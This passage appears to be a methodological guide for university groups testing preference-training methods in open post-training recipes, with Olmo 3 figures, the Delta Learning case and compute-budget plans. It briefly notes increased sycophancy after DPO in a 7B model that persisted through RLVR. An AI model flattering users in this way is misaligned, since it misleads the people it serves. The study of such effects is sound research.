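| 32B reasoning, longer reinforcement learning | 69.1 → 78.6 → 69.1 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 83.6 |
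| 7B Instruct | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 |
| 32B Instruct | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |

DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's AlpacaEval score 9.5 points above its SFT score. About half of that gain remained after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and none remained after 2,300 steps. DPO may still have helped, because the same reinforcement learning without it might have pushed the score below the SFT score. Only a run without DPO, as in step 6, could show whether it did.

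Safety rose by 14.8 points with longer reinforcement learning in the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, but fell by 3.2 points during DPO in the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model and only partly recovered. A new preference method might therefore look unsafe after its own stage even though a later stage fixes the problem, or look safe and still lead to a worse final model. Sycophancy needs a separate test because the increase found in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after DPO persisted through RLVR.

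The group should report the average number of tokens per answer alongside the scores, because longer reasoning tends to raise scores on mathematics benchmarks such as AIME. When two Instruct checkpoints had similar average scores, the Olmo 3 team gave more weight to benchmarks on which longer answers don't help. The group could also set the same token limit for both methods and count unfinished answers as wrong.

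### Recipes that outside groups can reuse

A recipe is suitable for this test if outsiders can obtain its data, the checkpoints between stages, its training code and its evaluation code. Three recipes come close to this or meet it fully:

| | Tülu 3 (2024) | SmolLM3 (2025) | Olmo 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Ai2 | Hugging Face | Ai2 |
| Sizes | 8B, 70B and 405B | 3B | 7B and 32B |
| Main post-training stages | SFT, DPO, RLVR | SFT and a DPO-type stage | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
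| Data | Post-training only (the base model is Llama 3.1) | Pretraining mixture and post-training | All stages |
| Checkpoints between stages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For most groups, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model is the best choice. Its recipe has a full reinforcement learning stage after DPO, covering mathematics, code, precise instruction following and chat, and its developers publish their training logs. Tülu 3 allows a similar test on a Llama base model, though that model's pretraining data are not public. SmolLM3 is smaller and easier to retrain, but its recipe has no reinforcement learning after the preference stage, so researchers can't use it as is to test whether a gain survives RLVR.

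The same limit applies to LLM-jp-4 from 2026. *Olmo 3* also classes LLM360's K2-V2 as fully open, and its developers updated the pretraining checkpoint in January 2026. But K2-V2 has 70 billion parameters, too many for most university groups to retrain.

A gain that remains after Olmo 3's RLVR stage might still disappear in newer recipes where the final model learns from several specialist teachers. Testing the method in two recipes, such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, would partly guard against results that depend on a single recipe, though both come from Ai2 and share many datasets and methods.

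### Held-out evaluations and integration tests

Developers make hundreds of choices by looking at benchmark scores, so a recipe may do better on those benchmarks than on others. Held-out evaluations are benchmarks that developers don't look at until they have made all their choices. The Olmo 3 team set aside four such benchmarks for its base models and ran them only after the release.

Two models can rank differently on development and held-out benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmarks used during development, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scored 54.7 and Gaperon 8B, another open model, scored 16.9. On DeepMind's mathematics problems, which were held out, Olmo 3 scored 23.7 and Gaperon scored 34.1. Olmo 3 may have been too closely fitted to the development benchmarks, or Gaperon may have trained on material more like DeepMind's problems. In either case, the development scores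 alone would have given a misleading picture of how the two models differ.

IFEval and IFBench can together test whether post-training improves instruction following beyond the constraints used in training. The Olmo 3 team trained its models on constraints from IFEval but kept IFBench's test constraints out of training. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score by 12.3 points on IFEval and 13.3 on IFBench, so the improvement extended to new kinds of instruction. A group testing a preference method should likewise tune it on the recipe's development benchmarks and run the held-out benchmarks once, on the final models. If the group adjusts the method after seeing the held-out results, it needs new held-out tests.

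Model teams also have to find out whether changes that work separately still work together. The Olmo 3 team tested new data for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, in two steps. It first trained a model on 5 billion tokens from a new dataset and 5 billion from ordinary web pages, and compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web pages. It then ran an integration test, training a model on a full mixture of 100 billion tokens that combined the promising datasets. The team gave this model a quick round of SFT so that it could also run the post-training benchmarks.

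Between the first and third of five rounds of integration tests, the base model's average score rose by 1.0 point, but the average after SFT rose by only 0.1. By the fifth round, the base model's average had risen 3.4 points since the first, and the average after SFT had risen 2.1. The two averages cover different benchmarks, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable, but the improvements made by the third round evidently did little for the model after SFT.

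The team used similar tests in post-training. For reinforcement learning, it ran each dataset separately for 500 to 1,000 steps, tried new algorithms on mathematics only, and periodically tested the whole mixture. A university group can do this on a small scale by repeating the full comparison after every few changes to its method. Changes that look beneficial alone can cause problems when combined, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

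### What a cheaper test can replace

Rerunning reinforcement learning is the hardest part for a university group. It took the Olmo 3 team six days for the 7-billion reasoning model, even with its faster software. Several cheaper tests can replace part of the work:

| Cheaper test | What it can replace | What it can't replace |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from a released SFT checkpoint | Pretraining and SFT | A check with a different SFT model |
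| Measuring pass@64 after the preference stage | A first screening on tasks with checkable answers | Tests of chat, safety and length in the final model |
| A short reinforcement learning run | A check for instability or a rapid loss of the gain | The final ranking of the methods |
| Reinforcement learning on one type of task | A test of whether the gain on that task survives | A test of trade-offs between tasks |

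Starting from a released SFT checkpoint loses very little, because the earlier stages are the same whichever preference method follows. The other shortcuts are riskier. Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest early in reinforcement learning may not be the best at the end. Between steps 750 and 2,300, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model's IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval score fell by 5.1 points. A comparison at step 750 would have missed both changes.

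Training on one type of task can make a preference method's gain in chat look more fragile than it is, as the fall in AlpacaEval scores during instruction-only training shows. Training and testing only on mathematics can also hide a problem, because a method that improves mathematics may make the model worse at chat.

A group with enough compute for only a few runs could use pass@64 and the ordinary benchmarks to choose one version of its method, then run the full RLVR stage on a model trained with that version and on one trained with DPO. If it can't run RLVR, it should claim only that its method improves the model right after preference training.

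## How one university method reached a released model

Delta Learning went from a university paper to a released model within months, and the people involved have described much of the process. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presented the method in July, and Ai2 used it later that year in both the reasoning and Instruct versions of Olmo 3. The hypothesis is that the difference in quality between the two answers in a preference pair (the delta) matters more than the quality of the better answer. If so, a model can learn from answers no better than its own, and small, cheap models can write the preference data.

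### Learning from answers below the model's own level

Geng and colleagues hypothesized that SFT on the chosen answers would make the model worse, or at best leave it unchanged, but that preference training on the same pairs would still lead it to produce better answers than the chosen ones.

Their simplest experiment used the number of bold section headings in an answer as its "quality". Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training:

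| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

SFT reduced the number of headings the model wrote towards three. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two increased the number until the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The controls in the last two rows rule out the possibility that DPO adds headings whatever the pairs contain. The experiment also exposes a danger, since the pairs trained the model to add headings without showing it when to stop.

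A second experiment tested general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and the team paired each answer with one from the weaker 3-billion-parameter Llama. DPO on these pairs raised the 8-billion model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels swapped lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain could be noise, but the three runs ranked in the predicted order.

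### Replacing the Tülu 3 preference data

The main test started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model. Ai2's original recipe used 22 strong models, by Geng and Lambert's count, and GPT-4o's scoring alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting checkpoint but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. They assumed the larger model's answer was better instead of using a judge. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original compute.

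These are averages over 11 benchmarks, with two other weak pairs for comparison:

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

A lead of 0.4 points is too small to count as a win over the original data, but matching that data at a much lower cost is impressive. The baseline was also hard to dispute because it was Ai2's own released DPO model.

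The "weak" model, Qwen 2.5 3B, outscored the SFT model on MATH by 63.1 to 31.2, so the trained model's rise to 42.6 may just come from learning from a better teacher. The IFEval results are stronger evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0, below the Tülu model's 71.3, yet training on its answers raised the Tülu model to 78.6.

To see how large the quality gap has to be, the team built 21 datasets, one from each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off, and the original Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve. DPO made the Tülu model worse on two datasets, in which the 72-billion model wrote the chosen answers and the 32- or 14-billion model wrote the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that the Tülu model was learning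 to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own.

Improving the chosen answer also helped, but mostly up to the trained model's own level. This partly conflicts with Pan and colleagues' finding that the chosen answer's quality matters most. The two studies may have tested different ranges of answer quality, since widening an already large gap between chosen and rejected answers would add little, while improving chosen answers that are below the model's level would add a lot. The benchmark may also matter. Pan and colleagues' clearest results came from AlpacaEval 2, where scores varied far more across Geng and colleagues' three weak datasets (from 15.8% to 36.1%) than the overall averages did.

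The main result survived several changes to the setup:

- **Labels.** GPT-4o agreed with the model-size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9.
- **Starting model.** The same method raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.
- **Loss.** SimPO reached 62.4 on the same pairs after a search over its settings.

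The method did poorly on safety, lowering the average over six tests from 93.2 to 85.5, while the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 87.3. The size rule prefers the larger model's answers even where that model is worse. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so preferring its answers probably made the trained model less safe.

### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

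Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model. A student with weights $\theta_0$ classifies random points $x$ as 0 or 1, and weights $\theta^*$ would classify every point correctly. A better teacher $\theta_c$ supplies the chosen label $y_c$ for each point, and a worse teacher $\theta_r$ supplies the rejected label $y_r$. Training raises the log-probability of $y_c$ and lowers that of $y_r$.

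The student's own predictions cancel out of the update, which leaves $(y_c - y_r)\,x$ for each point. Averaged over all points, the update is:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}\right)$$

Accuracy in this setting depends only on the angle between a model's weights and $\theta^*$. The better teacher has the smaller angle, so the difference between the teachers' weights points partly towards $\theta^*$, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. With many dimensions, these are nearly perpendicular to the student's errors, so they reduce the student's accuracy only slightly at first.

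When a student is 80% accurate and its two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of random teacher pairs will improve the student if there are more than 2,000 dimensions. But the improvement can be small. If all the errors are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%, then falls towards 57% as training continues. The proof therefore explains how such gains are possible, but not why they were so large in language models. The fall in accuracy is also a reason to tune the amount of training, which the Olmo 3 team later found necessary.

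### From the paper to Olmo 3

For its reasoning model, Ai2 paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B. According to *Olmo 3*, this was partly a practical choice. The judged approach needs a varied pool of models, and few open models made their reasoning available. The team compared two uses of the data on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks |
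|---|---|
| None (starting SFT model) | 70.3 |
| Further SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Further SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO added 7.5 points on AIME 2025 and 5.6 on LiveCodeBench, but lowered IFEval by 4.5. The stage comparison in the previous section showed that most of DPO's average gain remained after RLVR.

Unlike in the original paper, the chosen answers here weren't weak. Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on these benchmarks, 13 points above the model in training. The team guesses that imitation failed because the model had already seen better examples during SFT. Unsuitable SFT settings could also have contributed. The experiment supports the claim that a contrast can help where imitation no longer does, but it doesn't test whether a model can learn from answers below its own level.

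For the Instruct model, the team first tried to modernise its older judged data with newer answering models and GPT-4.1 as judge. This brought no improvement, probably because nearly all the answers were now good and the pairs had little contrast. The team then applied the idea behind Delta Learning to the judged pairs. It made sure that weak models contributed answers to every prompt, and always rejected the worst answer:

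| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Older OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Judged pairs from newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, without a judge | 57.6 |
| Judged and weak-model pairs combined | 60.4 |

The final dataset combined both kinds of pairs. The combination scored 2.8 points higher than the weak-model pairs alone, but about 70% of that lead comes from one benchmark, BigBenchHard. Without it, the lead is 1.0 point, so combining the two kinds may help less than it appears from the table. The team also added 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations, in which the chosen and rejected versions differ only in the last answer.

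Delta Learning transferred in the first two senses defined at the start, though only narrowly in the second. It improved Ai2's models, and on the Instruct model it beat the older data and roughly tied with the improved judged pairs. The size of the gain transferred less consistently. It was 6.2 points in the paper, 5.7 on the Instruct model and 2.6 on the reasoning model, though these averages cover different benchmarks and are only roughly comparable.

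### What the paper had not prepared the team for

In a July 2026 talk, Geng and Lambert described the problems that came up between the paper and the release. One was that the model introduced itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. A model trained on other models' answers can easily learn to do this, and a standard benchmark average won't reveal it. The Olmo 3 team filtered the chosen answers for other developers' identities but left the rejected answers alone, because it thought mistakes there might provide a useful contrast.

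Length bias was harder to foresee because the original data had the opposite pattern. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, possibly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The larger Qwen3 model, however, wrote longer answers than the smaller one. *Olmo 3* reports that the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of these pairs, and the trained model became wordy.

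The Instruct team responded by applying the 100-token limit on length differences, described earlier, to chat and multi-turn data. It tried several limits and compared the best model from each, weighing benchmark scores against answer length. In informal tests, staff almost always preferred the model with shorter answers. The talk also mentions a model that scored better on hallucination benchmarks but seemed to hallucinate more in use. Geng and Lambert apparently attributed this to length bias too.

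The paper had reused Tülu 3's prompts, so no search for a good mix was needed. The Olmo 3 team found choosing prompts confusing, because adding programming prompts could lower programming scores. The team tested the effect of each subject area, put together nine mixes by hand and kept the one that scored best.

The best dataset size was also hard to predict. AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores stopped improving at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 scores kept improving beyond that. The team therefore tuned dataset size along with the learning rate. The original experiments had used about 265,000 pairs.

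Other stages were changing at the same time, including the SFT checkpoint that DPO started from, so a preference dataset tuned on an earlier checkpoint might need tuning again.

Larger runs also failed for reasons unrelated to preference learning. The fixes in the talk include changes to the settings for communication between GPUs, the way the model was split across them, and the code that computes its outputs. These failures aren't evidence against Delta Learning, but a laboratory that can't run a method at full size may never find out whether it works.

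### A similar choice at Hugging Face

Hugging Face also used these two Qwen3 models. Its *SmolLM3* (2025), published in the same month as the Delta Learning paper, describes a model that can answer with or without reasoning. For the reasoning mode, the team took chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. For the other mode, it used the judged Tülu 3 pairs. It trained the model on both sets with anchored preference optimization (APO), a variant of DPO that had done better in its internal tests.

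Hugging Face reports improvements in mathematics, science, programming, chat and several other areas after this stage. It doesn't compare the Qwen3 pairs with other preference data, so it isn't clear how much the pairs contributed. Performance on long documents fell. The team traced this mainly to an earlier stage of training, though the preference examples were also limited to 24,000 tokens. The team restored long-document performance by averaging the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint, which received a 10% share.

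SmolLM3 shows that a team could choose such pairs without Geng's involvement. It is weaker evidence that the pairs are better than the alternatives, or that two teams discovered this independently. In his post about *Olmo 3*, Lambert says Ai2 "converged on a very similar method", but Ai2 published later, used the same two models and cites SmolLM3.

### Study design and personal involvement

The original study's design probably made adoption easier. Geng and colleagues tested their data on Ai2's own checkpoint, prompts and benchmarks, and compared the result with Ai2's released model, so Ai2 could see how the method would perform in a recipe it already used. Delta Learning also changed only the data, which preserved the low cost, stability and ease of iteration that Lambert gives in his post as reasons for keeping DPO.

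The controlled experiments may have been just as important. They provided evidence that the quality gap drives the improvement, so when the modernised judged pairs failed, the Olmo 3 team had a possible explanation and a way to fix them. If the team had only had a high benchmark score to go on, it could have copied the dataset but would have lacked that explanation.

The study had other limitations. All the answers in its main test came from other models, it trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and its main comparison stopped after preference training. Ai2 still adopted the method, but the study missed some later problems because it had not tested beyond these limits.

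But Ai2 was also unusually well placed to adopt it. *Olmo 3* lists Geng as a core contributor with affiliations at both Ai2 and the University of Washington, an arrangement similar to embedding a student in a laboratory. Four of the paper's seven authors worked on Olmo 3, and one of them, Hamish Ivison, had also worked on Tülu 3. They knew the method well, could work out why a run had gone wrong, and had an obvious interest in its success. If the method had come from strangers, Ai2 might have dropped it the first time the model called itself ChatGPT, even if it was equally well designed.

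## Spending a limited compute budget

Ai2 had a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs for Olmo 3. A university group with a small fraction of that can't run every test described so far. It can first eliminate weak candidates with tests that need little compute, then run the compute-heavy tests only on methods that pass.

### What published studies cost

Researchers usually count compute in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour). Li's comparison of post-training algorithms took about 235 on H100s. The study of DPO settings by Mahadik and colleagues took 11,849, although it had fewer runs. The averages below follow from their totals:

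| | Li | Mahadik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | About 240 | 142 |
| Model sizes | Mostly 1.5B | 0.6B to 14B |
| Training examples per run | About 1,200 (except in reinforcement learning) | 60,000 or 259,000 |
| Longest example, in tokens | 512 | 2,048 or 4,096 |
| Training per run | 0.7 GPU-hours | 60 GPU-hours |
| Evaluation per run | 0.25 GPU-hours | 24 GPU-hours |

Li's typical run used a small model and a few short mathematics problems, but nearly half of the total compute went to 19 runs that used either the 7-billion-parameter model or reinforcement learning on the smallest model.

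Evaluation took Mahadik and colleagues 3,395 GPU-hours because they tested about ten checkpoints from every run on eleven benchmarks and used two judges for chat. Using smaller models reduces evaluation compute only a little, because the judge stays the same size. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model on the Dolci data, evaluation took 410 GPU-hours and training only 234. A group can save a lot of compute by evaluating only the checkpoints that will affect a decision.

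Reinforcement learning usually takes far more compute than preference training. For Olmo 3, Morrison, Smith and Strubell report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) that one DPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model took 225 to 286 GPU-hours, while RLVR for the 7-billion Instruct model took 3,777. Generating the answers that RLVR learns from took 3,305 of those hours. Reasoning models write much longer answers, so DPO and RLVR together took 10,046 GPU-hours for the 7-billion reasoning model and 96,561 for the 32-billion one.

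Other recipes vary widely:

- *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours of RLVR for its two models, compared with 327 for all their earlier training stages. Failed attempts at RLVR took another 775.
- In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), one run took 960 GPU-hours at 7 billion parameters and 720 at 1.5 billion, so the much smaller model saved only a quarter.
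- *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) is an exception, with 763 GPU-hours for a 40-step reinforcement learning run and about 17,205 for SFT.

The compute for a final run also excludes the experiments that led to it. Morrison and colleagues found that development used 97.1% of the compute for DPO in Olmo 3, or about 33 GPU-hours for every GPU-hour of the final runs.

In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 GPU cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*. At these rates, 2,000 GPU-hours cost about $5,500 to $7,100. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 prices had risen 35% since January, so a grant fixed in dollars at the start of the year would now buy about a quarter fewer hours. Providers had also sold out of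 on-demand GPUs, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, so a group may need to reserve time well in advance.

Some groups don't have to rent compute. Mahadik and colleagues had computing time at TU Dresden's high-performance computing centre, which suggests that academic allocations can be well over 2,000 GPU-hours.

### A plan for 2,000 GPU-hours

Suppose a group wants to know whether any of four versions of a new method beats DPO, and it has two datasets of about 60,000 preference pairs each. On UltraFeedback, which is about that size, Mahadik and colleagues' runs averaged 8 GPU-hours at 4 billion parameters and 19 at 8 billion. The group assumes that the new method takes as many GPU-hours as DPO. It allows 1 GPU-hour for a quick evaluation and 3 for a full one, because Mahadik and colleagues' totals imply roughly 0.5 to 4 per checkpoint.

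| Step | Work | GPU-hours | Result that stops the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare | Sample and label answers, check the judge, rerun a published baseline | 100 | The baseline doesn't match its published score and nobody can find out why |
| 2. Screen | At 4B, train DPO and four candidates with eight settings each, up to 30% of a full run | 136 | Training collapses at every setting (drop that candidate) |
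| 3. Finish the leaders | Complete the runs with each method's two best settings | 86 | All candidates are more than 5 points behind DPO (take only a random one to step 4) |
| 4. Move to a larger model | At 8B, try six settings each for DPO, the leading candidate and a random one, up to 30%, then finish each method's best run | 170 | Both candidates are more than 5 points behind DPO |
| 5. Tune on the second dataset | Try six settings each for DPO and the better candidate at both sizes, up to 30% | 121 | The candidate is more than 5 points behind at both sizes |
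| 6. Confirm | Train both methods at both sizes on both datasets, with four new seeds each | 528 | The 95% interval for the average gain includes zero |
| 7. Test in a recipe | Run a shortened RLVR stage on one 8B model from each method | 606 | The gain disappears (claim only an improvement before RLVR) |
| Reserve | Failed runs and repeats | 253 | – |

A method that fails at step 4 has used 492 GPU-hours, about a quarter of the budget. The group should still report the failure, with the settings it tried.

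Screening on a model smaller than 4 billion parameters would save little compute. The UltraFeedback runs averaged 5.4 GPU-hours at 1.7 billion parameters and 5.8 at 0.6 billion. The best DPO settings at those sizes also tended to do badly on larger models.

**Partial runs.** With eight settings, training all of them to 30% and finishing only the best two takes the compute of 3.8 full runs instead of eight. Mahadik and colleagues simulated successive halving, a more gradual method that drops about half of the remaining settings after 400, 800 and 1,600 of roughly 2,030 updates. It would take the compute of about 3.4 full runs but needs more evaluations. They made no cuts at 200 updates because the rankings for the two largest models were still far from the final ones.

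**The five-point rule.** If scores vary between seeds as much as in the earlier invented example (a standard deviation of 1.8 points), a candidate as good as DPO would score more than 5 points below it only about 2% of the time. A stricter rule would save compute but discard more good methods.

**The shortened RLVR stage.** Each model gets 300 GPU-hours, about 8% of what RLVR took for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. The long second stage of RLVR in *CantoneseLLM v2* took roughly 430 GPU-hours (calculated by subtraction) for 400 steps at 8 billion parameters. At that rate, 300 GPU-hours might allow about 280 similar steps, which is enough to notice unstable training or a rapid loss of the gain, but not to rank the methods. The group should choose the seed for this stage in advance.

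### The smallest gain the plan can detect

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% threshold, the true gain must be at least about:

$$(t_{0.975}+t_{0.80})\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $n$ is the number of runs per method. The two $t$ values come from Student's t-distribution and add up to about 3 in this plan. With $s$ at 1.8 points, step 6 can detect the following:

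| Comparison | Runs per method | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| One size and one dataset | 4 | 4.3 points |
| One size, average of both datasets | 8 | 2.7 points |
| Average of all four combinations | 16 | 1.9 points |

Spreading the runs over four combinations gives a fairly precise average and shows whether the method works in more than one setting, but it doesn't give a precise answer for any single setting. The gain would have to change by about 3.7 points between the two sizes for the plan to detect it, so the plan could easily miss a drop from 3 points to 1.

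The group should recalculate these figures from its own runs. If the standard deviation were 3 points, the smallest detectable average gain would rise from 1.9 to 3.1 points. The calculation also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, which training more seeds doesn't reduce.

### Why one candidate should be random

The main danger in this order of tests is that step 3 discards a method that would have been the best on a larger model. In Li's study, for example, SimPO came last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion under strict scoring. Ai2 takes a similar risk. According to *Olmo 3*, it developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model.

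The plan reduces the danger by taking two candidates to 8 billion parameters: the leader and one of the other three, chosen at random. If the screening puts the truly best candidate first with probability $p$, the chance that it is among the two is $p + (1-p)/3$:

| How well the screening works | Leader only | Leader and a random candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right ($p$ = 70%) | 70% | 80% |
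| No better than chance ($p$ = 25%) | 25% | 50% |
| Best candidate never leads ($p$ = 0) | 0% | 33% |

The extra candidate uses about 57 GPU-hours, or 3% of the budget. Choosing the runner-up instead of a random candidate would be better if the screening is noisy but roughly right. A random choice is safer if the ranking at the small size is systematically wrong, because then the runner-up may be a poor choice too.

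If the random candidate beats the leader by more than 5 points at 8 billion parameters, the group has reason to distrust its screening and can use the reserve to test the two discarded candidates at that size, which would take about 113 GPU-hours. A smaller lead could easily be chance. A group that includes a random candidate in every project can also count how often that candidate beats the leader, to learn whether its small models are a useful guide to larger ones.

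### With 300 or 20,000 GPU-hours

| | 300 GPU-hours | 2,000 GPU-hours | 20,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental at $2.74 per hour | About $820 | About $5,500 | About $55,000 |
| Candidates besides DPO | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Model sizes | 4B, with a brief check at 8B | 4B and 8B | 4B, 8B and 14B |
| Datasets | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Smallest detectable average gain | 3.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.6 points |
| RLVR | None | Two shortened runs | Three full runs |

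**At 300 GPU-hours,** the group can tune DPO and one candidate at 4 billion parameters and compare them with five seeds each. It can then retune both at 8 billion parameters and finish one run of each. It has to drop the second dataset, the random candidate and any test inside a recipe. It should therefore limit its claim to one dataset and the model right after preference training, and treat the result at 8 billion as only suggestive.

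The same money could buy a more precise result on a smaller problem. With runs as short as Li's, 20 seeds per method at 1.5 billion parameters would take at most 35 GPU-hours and could detect a gain of 1.6 points. But the result would cover only one small model and one narrow task, which may not help a laboratory.

**At 20,000 GPU-hours,** the largest addition is a full RLVR stage. Running it three times, starting from SFT alone, from DPO and from the new method, would take about 11,300 GPU-hours if each run used as much compute as RLVR did for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. Steps 1 to 6 of the smaller plan take another 1,100. Tuning both methods and training four seeds of each at 14 billion parameters, on a dataset as large as Dolci, would take about 2,200.

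That leaves about 5,400 GPU-hours in reserve. If RLVR failed as often as it did for *CantoneseLLM v2*, the failed runs alone would use about 5,200 of them. The full recipe would still have only one run per method, so a final difference of a point or two would remain uncertain. The group should also use an Instruct recipe, because two runs of DPO and RLVR for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model would exhaust the budget.

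## Arranging joint work with a laboratory

Even a very large compute budget doesn't give a university group access to a laboratory's own models, private data and internal tests. For those, the group needs a partner. Possible arrangements differ in what a researcher can test and in how much of the result outsiders can check:

| Arrangement | What a researcher can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Student embedded in a model team | A method in the recipe for the next model | Depends on a few people staying |
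| Internship or fellowship | One method in the current recipe | Often ends after a few months |
| Model access or fine-tuning credit | Judges, prompts and preference data with a strong model | The provider controls the training code |
| Laboratory reruns an outside method | Transfer to private models and data | Outsiders see only what the laboratory reports |
| Company releases preference data | A method on human labels | The answers come from older models |
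| Public model project | A method in a recipe that others can inspect | Models are usually weaker than the best closed ones |

### Students and interns

Delta Learning reached Olmo 3 through a student affiliated with both the University of Washington and Ai2. Geng and Lambert date the research to early 2025 and the model to December, so going from idea to release took most of a year.

Internships are much shorter. Ai2's *Research Internship, OLMo*, an advertisement for 2026, offered students 12 weeks in Seattle to lead their own project, train and release models, and write papers. The pay for PhD students was at a rate of $140,000 a year, or about $32,000 for the 12 weeks. A second Ai2 advertisement, *Research Internship, Advancing Open Agentic LLMs*, also offered a mentor, time on the institute's A100 and H100 clusters, and support for "freely publishing papers based on their internship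 work".

A twelve-week internship is long enough to tune both the method under study and DPO, train a model with each, and run both models through the later training stages, since RLVR for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took six days. But the intern would probably leave before the team replaced its SFT checkpoint or changed its prompt mix, and several of Delta Learning's problems appeared when such changes were made. A student who keeps a part-time affiliation after the internship could continue to follow the method.

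Both advertisements state that they are not employment contracts. Before starting, a student should therefore get written answers about who owns the code, whether anyone must approve a paper, and which checkpoints and data the university can keep.

### Ai2 after the departures of 2026

Ai2 has lost many of the people who made this arrangement work. GeekWire counted at least ten former staff members at Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. Lambert has left too. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he writes that he never managed to start another big post-training project after Olmo 3, and that fully open post-training recipes are falling further behind. Four of the seven mentors named in the OLMo internship advertisement have left, including Lambert, who was responsible for post-training.

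Ai2's main backer has also stopped providing an annual budget and now funds individual proposals, according to GeekWire. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* adds that this backer prefers applied AI to expensive work on frontier models. A university group may therefore have to help raise money for a joint project instead of joining one that is already funded.

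Ai2 still has substantial resources for open models. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia are supporting a $152 million project there, led by Noah Smith, who is also a professor at the University of Washington. Its new computing cluster is running, and the research lead of the Olmo team says Ai2's planned work includes reinforcement learning. In May 2026, the interim chief executive called open models fundamental to Ai2's work.

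Ai2's recent projects, however, are further from preference learning. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter research agent trained by reinforcement learning in simulated search environments. *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* advertises a postdoctoral post with access to Ai2's post-training infrastructure, but the work is on applying language models to brain-cell data. A student with a new preference method should first ask whether any Ai2 team is currently working on a preference stage that could use it.

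Three of the researchers who went to Microsoft kept their university positions, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who had led OLMo. Their students might gain a connection to a closed laboratory, but Ai2's promises about publication wouldn't apply there.

### Model access and reruns by a laboratory

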